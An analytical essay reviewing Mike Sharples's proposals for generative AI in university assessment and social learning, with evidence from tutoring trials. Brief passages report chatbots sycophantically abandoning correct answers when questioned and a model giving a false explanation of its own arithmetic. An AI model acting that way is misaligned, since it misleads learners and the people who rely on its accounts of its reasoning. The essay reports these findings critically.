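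The second exercise presents two GPT-3 answers to a question comparing Marx and Nietzsche. One contrasts Marx as a materialist with Nietzsche as an "idealist". The other describes both men as worried about industrial accidents and the spread of disease. This makes a good seminar discussion, because a group using the marking criteria would probably prefer the first answer for its structure, and might then notice that Nietzsche spent much of his career attacking idealism.

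It also depends on the answers having faults that students can find. Beetham expected models to start adding genuine references soon, and thought that crib sheets for spotting flaws in AI writing would be out of date before each semester ended. Teachers can still run the exercise with current models, but they may have to look for a weak argument or a missing point of view instead of relying on an invented study, as they once could.

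Sharples thought that taking turns with an AI to write a story would help students see writing as exploring a space of possibilities, particularly if the AI offered several continuations. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested something similar in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with no help and others with either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more novel and better written, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another.

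So each writer may do better while the class explores a narrower range of ideas. Sharples's version could turn out differently, because the participants got ideas before writing and didn't alternate paragraphs with the AI. A teacher could check by having students read their stories to each other, and perhaps by asking everyone to reject the AI's first continuation.

Beetham doubts that students should go to AI for this kind of help. She describes Sharples as a prominent advocate of it who has used the tools creatively himself. She argues that ChatGPT is bad at what students most need to improve, such as finding a voice and writing for a particular reader, and that they would do better to spend the time on human examples and practice. Her judgment of ChatGPT's quality is outdated, since it rests on brief experience with early models. Her point about time still holds, because a student who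 spends an hour prompting has an hour less to write.

Sharples also named peer assessment and teachback as better ways to assess for learning. In peer assessment, students comment on each other's drafts. Beetham suggests that final-year students first agree on criteria for good writing and are then graded on the quality of their comments. In teachback, a learner explains a topic back to someone else. A teacher could have pairs of students explain a theory to each other, with the listener asking questions until the explanation makes sense.

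### Could AI write the reflective assignments too?

In 2022 Sharples wrote that the project and its critical reflection "could not be generated by AI". This has turned out to be wrong. A model starts without the student's project or the teacher's comments, but the student can paste both into the prompt and ask for a thoughtful reflection in the first person.

Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity*, tested many teachers' closely related hope that "authentic" assignments, which resemble tasks people do outside the university, will resist AI. In experiments at two UK universities, markers generally couldn't tell which submissions had AI input, and the authenticity of the assignment made no difference. The journal received the paper in January 2024, so authentic assignments probably didn't resist even the models of 2023. Personal reflection doesn't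 seem safer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on AI in education, describes generated essays that persuasively imitated real students' reflections.

AI agents, which can operate a web browser by themselves, make assessment even harder. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) warns that they can complete many traditional online assessments without meaningful involvement from the student. Some teachers ask students to talk to a chatbot and then reflect on the conversation, but Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents* that a student could tell an agent to do both.

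By 2024 Sharples was more modestly recommending that teachers track the writing process or make assignments "harder for AI to generate", for example by basing them on lab work. This is more defensible, since AI can't attend a lab session. But it can write up the experiment, so the protection comes from the teacher seeing the student in the lab, not from the written report.

Beetham made a similar bet to Sharples's. She avoided calling any assignment "LLM-proof", but recommended building assignments around aspects of writing that language models "will always be bad at", such as holding a position and having a reason to defend it. A model may well have no position of its own, but it can still produce an essay that reads as if it had one, and the marker sees only the essay.

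### Changing the rules or changing the task

In Stephenson and Armstrong's December 2025 poll, 94% of students said they had used AI for assessed work. The most common use was to have a concept explained (61%), and 25% had generated text and edited it before using it. Only 12% had put AI text directly into their work, up from 3% in 2024. People may under-report what looks like cheating, so the true figure could be higher.

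Nearly two-thirds (65%) said assessment had changed a lot in response to AI. The poll can't show whether the changes were good, and some students complained that their exams and assignments had simply become harder. Others who don't use AI to write said they worried about false accusations, and one described avoiding certain words in essays in case they looked AI-generated.

Many universities have responded with rules on AI use. Stuff's *Assessment in the age of AI* (2025) gives the example of Leeds, which labels assignments red for no AI, amber for limited use and green where AI is encouraged. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call this a discursive change, because it consists only of instructions that students can ignore. They argue that such schemes create an "enforcement illusion", because they look like traffic lights but lack the enforcement that real ones have.

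They recommend structural changes, which alter the task itself, rather than discursive ones, such as telling students to use AI only for editing a take-home essay. A structural change would be to replace that essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, so that the teacher sees the work develop. For a coding assignment, the teacher could add an assessed conversation about the student's choices. Phillip Dawson told Times Higher Education that "we have no way of stopping people from using AI" without supervising them in some way.

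Corbin and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't report a trial comparing the two approaches. Their argument is persuasive about security, since a rule that nobody can enforce won't stop a student who wants to break it. But Mark Carrigan (2026) objects that rules also get teachers and students talking about AI, let shared norms develop, and make it possible to handle misconduct more precisely. Honest students also need to know what their teachers consider honest. MIT seems to want both approaches. Its committee asked for faster ways to change the curriculum, and in *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, the chair of its faculty, Levy (2026), urged instructors to make clear to students what use is appropriate in each class.

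Australia's higher education regulator commissioned guidance that largely follows the structural approach. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, whose co-authors include Dawson and Liu, say that detecting AI use with certainty is all but impossible. They also warn that allowing some AI use on a task usually means allowing it for the whole task. They describe two basic ways to make sure that graduates have learned something, and a third that combines them:

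- Every course unit includes at least one secure task, such as a supervised practical or an oral presentation, and nobody can pass the unit without completing it satisfactorily. Universities can do this quickly, but it means securing dozens of separate tasks.
- The university plans assessment across the whole degree and puts fewer secure tasks at important points. This may save work in the long run, but it takes a lot of coordination and suits a fixed professional degree better than one in which students choose freely.

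Lodge and colleagues share much of Sharples's view that supervised exams are costly and limited, though this approach seems to conflict with it. They warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar, which would narrow what universities assess and worsen existing inequities. They disagree with Sharples about what to do instead. He hoped that a well-chosen written assignment could assess students without an exam and without AI doing the work, but the evidence since 2022 is against him. Supervision doesn't require an exam, however, and teachback is already a secure task when done face to face. A teacher could keep Sharples's independent project and have each student explain it in person and answer questions.

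That would take more time than he allowed for. Fifteen minutes with each of 200 students takes 50 hours, on top of reading the reports. Planning across a degree would help, because students wouldn't need such a conversation in every unit.

Universities could then keep the unsupervised essay as practice, with feedback and little or no weight in the final grade. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities keep teaching essay writing, since some students who already rely on AI may never have learned it properly. But getting students to do the practice is difficult. The University of Georgia's guidance suggests that students are most tempted to avoid the work in compulsory courses they find uninteresting. A supervised task at the end of term also gives them little immediate reason to write in week three.

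## AI as a partner in learning conversations

Students learn by talking to each other, and Sharples thinks AI could join these conversations. In *Towards Social Generative AI for Education*, Sharples (2023) noted that most discussion of AI in education assumes one student or teacher typing prompts into one chatbot. He proposed "social generative AI", in which several people and several AI systems take part in a continuing conversation. They would also search the web, draw shared maps of what they know, and contribute to online resources.

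Sharples envisions students and an AI sharing one conversation that carries on from week to week. If four students are investigating why their town floods, the AI might bring up last week's disagreement about whether new housing was to blame, find the rainfall records, and ask what evidence would settle it. If each student asks a chatbot separately, they may never see each other's answers.

Sharples expected AI to follow the path of the web, which began as a tool for a narrow task, grew enormously, and then became social. This is a reason to expect social AI to spread, but not to expect people to learn much from it, because social networks spread for reasons other than teaching. He based his claim about learning on an older theory.

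### Pask's theory of conversation

Gordon Pask was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, and he built teaching machines from the 1950s on. He saw conversation as the basic process of learning, in which people explore how their understandings differ, try things out, and reach agreement. They also converse with themselves when they question their own assumptions. Sharples recommends Pask's teachback method for assessment. It checks that an agreement is genuine, because someone who agreed without understanding can't explain the topic back.

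In *nQuire and FutureLearn*, Sharples (2018) divided a learning conversation into two levels. At the level of actions, a learner and a partner try to solve a problem and ask "how" and "what" questions. At the level of descriptions, they explain what they did and ask "why". For example, two children making a boat out of clay might find that a ball sinks and a bowl floats. This solves the practical problem, but they still have to work out that the bowl floats because it pushes aside more water. They also need a shared medium at each level, such as a tank of water for the experiments and a drawing for the explanation.

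In 1975 Pask imagined computers as part of a medium inhabited by "minds in motion". Sharples explains that Pask used "mind" for any language system that can give rise to thought, feeling or behavior, which could include a theatre script or a political manifesto. A language model easily meets a definition this broad, but that doesn't show that an AI is a good partner to learn with. Pask's idea of agreement is more demanding, because a partner has to notice where its view differs from the learner's and should change its view only for a reason.

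### The roles Sharples gives AI

The 2023 paper describes six roles that AI could already play in group learning. In his 2024 slides, Sharples added four more: personal tutor, dynamic assessor, and two that help teachers prepare, lesson planner and quiz generator. These are the eight that involve students:

| Role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility engine | Offers other ways of expressing an idea | Students run one prompt several times and compare the answers |
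| Socratic opponent | Argues with the students | Students take turns challenging it, then each writes an essay |
| Collaboration coach | Helps a group research and solve problems | A group looks up information for an assignment |
| Co-designer | Helps throughout a design project | Students ask for ideas for a "classroom of the future" |
| Exploratorium | Provides ways to explore data | Students try out different charts of a census |
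| Storyteller | Writes stories with diverse characters and views | Students take turns continuing the story |
| Personal tutor | Teaches one student and gives immediate feedback | The AI asks one question at a time and adapts to the answers |
| Dynamic assessor | Gives the teacher a profile of each student | The student shares the AI's summary of a tutorial |

The roles reached many universities through UNESCO's quick start guide to ChatGPT in higher education, which Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini wrote in April 2023. It lists ten roles, credits them to Sharples, and gives an example of each. The list already included the personal tutor and dynamic assessor, as well as a study buddy, a motivator and a "guide on the side". Most of the examples would work for one person using ChatGPT alone, an arrangement Sharples wanted to get away from. His paper, two months later, left out the roles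 that suit individuals best and added the storyteller.

One of the paper's examples shows why a group might be useful. Sharples had ChatGPT rewrite a meeting between a Chinese student, Ling, and an American professor, avoiding stereotypes and "cliched language". The new version refers to the professor as "they", which addresses gender, but Ling still finds her way through a "labyrinth" of buildings and takes a deep breath before knocking, and the professor still has a welcoming smile. A student working alone might accept this, but a group is more likely to include someone who objects.

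For the personal tutor role, Sharples gives students a prompt to fill in with a subject, a topic and their level. It tells the AI to keep assessing what the student knows and, on request, to write a summary for the teacher, which is what the dynamic assessor role provides. The summary could save a teacher time, but its accuracy depends on the AI's judgment of the student, and it doesn't prove who was typing.

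### "Can conflict be fruitful?"

Sharples's most detailed example is the Socratic opponent. Students ask the AI a contentious question, in this case "Can conflict be fruitful?" Each student in turn considers the latest response and challenges the AI to clarify or defend it.

In the extract Sharples prints, GPT-4 has said that the effect of conflict depends on how people manage it, and that good communication skills and empathy help. The next challenge is whether conflict is "only fruitful for the elite" if its benefits depend on the right training or a constructive culture. The response is "Not at all", because anyone can learn the skills, whatever their background.

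That apparent answer changes the question. Anyone may be able to learn to handle conflict, while in practice mostly privileged people get the chance. The next student would do well to ask who receives the training. Another might question whether fruitful conflict has to be respectful, since strikes and the campaign for women's votes achieved a lot without much courtesy. So the exercise can work well even when the AI argues badly, provided the students notice the flaws in its argument.

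An opponent that gives in is a harder problem for Pask's theory. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that chatbots of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. The conversation then ends in agreement without anyone learning why the answer was right. Newer models may be firmer, and a teacher can tell the AI to hold its position until someone gives a good reason to drop it.

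### Care without emotion

Sharples argued that generative AI could play these roles but couldn't yet take part fully in a learning community. Members of such a community, he said, have a responsibility to understand the context, adjust to one another's needs, and respect one another's rights and dignity. He thought people care about each other and about learning well, but he called generative AI "intrinsically careless and uncaring".

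Sharples defined care as "a commitment to fulfil one's responsibilities in a respectful and empathetic manner", and said that it isn't an emotion. This makes the word "intrinsically" puzzling. A machine without feelings would lack care by nature if care required them, but if care is a commitment, the AI of 2023 lacked it because of how companies had built it. Sharples goes on to discuss how they could build it in.

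Behavior alone might be enough, since we often judge people by what they do. A tired teacher may feel nothing for a class on Friday afternoon, but if she still notices that one student is lost and goes back over the problem, she has met the commitment. An AI that reliably did the same would seem to meet it too.

One friendly conversation wouldn't show this, because a company could design a chatbot to seem caring just to keep students using it. Better evidence would come from cases where the student's interests conflict with the company's, such as when a student would do better to close the app and talk to a friend.

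Commitment also includes accountability, which good behaviour alone doesn't provide. When teachers let students down, others can hold them responsible, and they can apologise and do better. If an AI tutor fails a student, the people who can answer for it work for the company or the school. So on Sharples's definition an AI could probably behave with care, but people would still have to bear the responsibility. This fits his view that the whole system of people and machines has to be responsible, not only each model in it.

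### His remedies

Sharples suggested starting from human rights, and cited Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. The company first trains a model to criticise and revise its own responses according to written principles, some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then uses that model to evaluate the final model's outputs during training.

Principles like these may stop an AI from demeaning a student. They help less with the decisions a tutor routinely makes, such as whether to give a hint or the answer, because neither choice violates anyone's rights. Sharples recognised that more was needed, and wanted AI that also helps people develop as learners and express their own cultures.

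He also worried about competition. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued in 2023 that competitive pressure would favor selfish AI, and Sharples proposed designing systems that explicitly promote cooperation with people. He wanted learners to control their data and their learning, and he ruled out manipulating or deceiving them for commercial or other non-educational purposes. That wording seems to allow harmless pretence in teaching, such as an AI acting as an opponent or as a confused pupil for a student to teach.

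### The abilities he asked for

Sharples compared AI with a model of human learning by John Hattie and Gregory Donoghue, in which learners set goals, acquire knowledge, consolidate it, and transfer it to new areas. ChatGPT could do some of this in 2023, but it started each chat from scratch and didn't consolidate what came up in a conversation. He concluded that a full partner must set explicit goals, have a long-term memory, build lasting models of its users, reflect on its output, learn from its mistakes, and explain its reasoning.

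AI systems now have most of these abilities to some degree:

- Goals. Agents can break a task into steps, carry them out, and check whether they have finished.
- Memory and models of users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information about a user from one chat to the next. This is some way from a teacher's picture of what a student misunderstands.
- Reflection. Many models criticise and revise a draft in their working notes before they answer.
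- Learning from mistakes. A system can save a note about an error, but a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model.
- Explained reasoning. Models explain themselves fluently, but the explanation may not be true.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example of a model falsely explaining how it reached an answer. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately. When they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. A pupil would still find that explanation useful.

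Sharples said these abilities "will require new hybrid neuro-symbolic AI systems", which combine neural networks with explicit rules and representations of people and the world. This was mostly wrong, since companies got memory and planning largely by training language models further and connecting them to stored text, search and other software. You could call a language model that runs a calculator a hybrid, but it lacks the explicit model of people he described. He had better reason to want symbolic AI for transparency, since reliable explanations are still missing.

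Companies have also begun to put AI into group conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, where up to 20 people could talk with ChatGPT and the model could decide when not to reply. At launch, ChatGPT didn't use its saved memory of individual users in these chats. This was sensible for privacy, but the AI had less information about each student in a group than in a private chat. Sharples wants AI to keep lasting models of learners and also wants learners to control their data, two aims that are hard to combine in a group.

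### What trials of AI tutoring have found

Older tutoring software, built around specific subjects, has generally helped students, according to *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026). The results with chatbots depend heavily on how they respond when a student is stuck.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's instructions included the solutions and common mistakes, and directed it to give hints rather than answers.

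| Practice with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students with the plain chatbot simply asked for the answer. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, which may partly explain why these students learned less, but a more accurate one would be even more tempting to copy from. The students didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor avoided this harm, but it didn't improve exam scores, even though students who used it did far better in practice.

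Another trial did find a gain. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard students. Half took the first lesson at home with an AI tutor while the others worked through it in class, and they swapped for the second. The median gain on a test was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically took less time. The researchers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to use. Students took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a month later.

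This is awkward for Sharples, because the class was a good example of social learning. Students worked on problems together with instructors' help, and on average did worse than students working alone with a chatbot. Two lessons at Harvard are too few to settle whether group learning is better over a year, but supporters of social AI can't assume that it is.

In late 2025, Google and the education company Eedi reported on a smaller trial, in which 165 students at five UK secondary schools got help with mathematics by text chat. Some chatted with a human tutor and others with Google's LearnLM model, with a human tutor checking each message before it was sent. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's messages with little or no change. Students who had the supervised AI solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those who had a human tutor alone.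 The difference is small and Google was testing its own product, but the result supports having AI and teachers work together.

In *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI*, Rogers (2025) argues that AI for learning should sometimes demand more effort from students. She points to an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues in which 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two history texts by taking notes, using a language model, or doing both. Three days later, the pupils understood and remembered a text better if they had taken notes on it, with or without the model, than if they had used the model alone, though most of them preferred using the model.

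### Evidence on groups

There is much less evidence on the group conversations at the center of Sharples's proposal. Rogers and her colleagues built VoiceViz, an agent that spoke up when a team analysing health data seemed stuck, with questions such as what might have caused a sudden spike. Teams had deeper discussions and came up with more hypotheses. This shows that a well-timed question can help, but VoiceViz followed a program and didn't generate its own contributions, so the study doesn't show that a language model could choose the right time to ask one.

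*A Cybernetic Guide to Implementing AI for Collaborative Learning* (Tilak, 2025) brings together four studies of AI in group learning and takes up Sharples's comparison with the web. All four studies were with adults, so we can't learn much from them about schools.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI in teams, in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and adding AI to a pair gave little further improvement in average quality. The study measured the quality of the ideas, not what participants learned, but it suggests that AI may replace a human partner as easily as it joins a group.

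A supporter of social AI could object to testing students without AI. Sharples writes that learning happens when the whole "distributed system" of people and machines builds understanding. Wegerif (2026), in *Generative AI and designing education for collective intelligence*, likewise wants education to aim at collective intelligence rather than individual performance. On this view, the Turkish exam tested only part of the system that had learned.

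This view has some merit for adults who will always have AI at work. But Sharples also wants students to question the AI's answers, which takes some knowledge of their own. A group that can't do the mathematics without AI will have trouble noticing when the AI is wrong.

### The wider system and the teacher's place in it

In July 2025 Sharples published *A systems approach to AI and education in a post-digital world* in the journal Theory Into Practice. "Post-digital" means that digital technology is already part of ordinary life. In his summary on Bluesky, Sharples (2025) said the article argues that AI "is not a single tool but a series of disruptions". The article sets out an agenda for reducing systemic blockers, building resilience, and designing more robust policy.

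The history of AI in coursework fits Sharples's description. A university that had based its policy on spotting fake references would have had to write a new one once chatbots could search for real references.

Others have named obstacles that no single teacher or product can remove. *Thematic Working Group 5* (2026), a report on AI literacy, lists poor planning for carrying out policies, too little research on the skills teachers need, and the concentration of power in the education technology industry. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* points out that a third of humanity is still offline, and that people with subscriptions get the best models.

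A systems approach is useful for explaining why good results may not spread, though it can easily become too general to tell a head teacher what to do. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Future of Learning* (2026) warns that findings from controlled studies don't always carry over to large-scale use. The Turkish tutor, for instance, gave hints to students in a supervised classroom. At home, a student who gets a hint can ask another chatbot for the answer, so the benefit depends on the homework and the marks attached to it as well as on the tutor.

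In April 2025 Sharples criticised companies that build tutoring systems "designed to replace human teachers and provide a curriculum of compliance". He gave little argument for this view, which he expressed in a single sentence recommending a post by James O'Hagan about AI schooling. He gives more of an argument in his 2023 paper, where he says that teachers start learning conversations and settle disputes in them, have specific knowledge to contribute, and deserve respect for nurturing learners.

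Yet his proposals could help a company that wanted to do without teachers. In September 2024 Sharples wrote that any education provider could use OpenAI's new voice model to offer Oxford-style tutorials on any subject, though he told readers they were right to be sceptical. The Harvard trial suggests that for some lessons students taught by an AI tutor would score well on tests, so the case for teachers must rest on other things, such as who is responsible for a student over several years and who decides what is worth learning. Sharples's tutor prompt allows for a teacher's involvement by producing a summary for them, but this helps only if the school still employs a teacher with time to read it.
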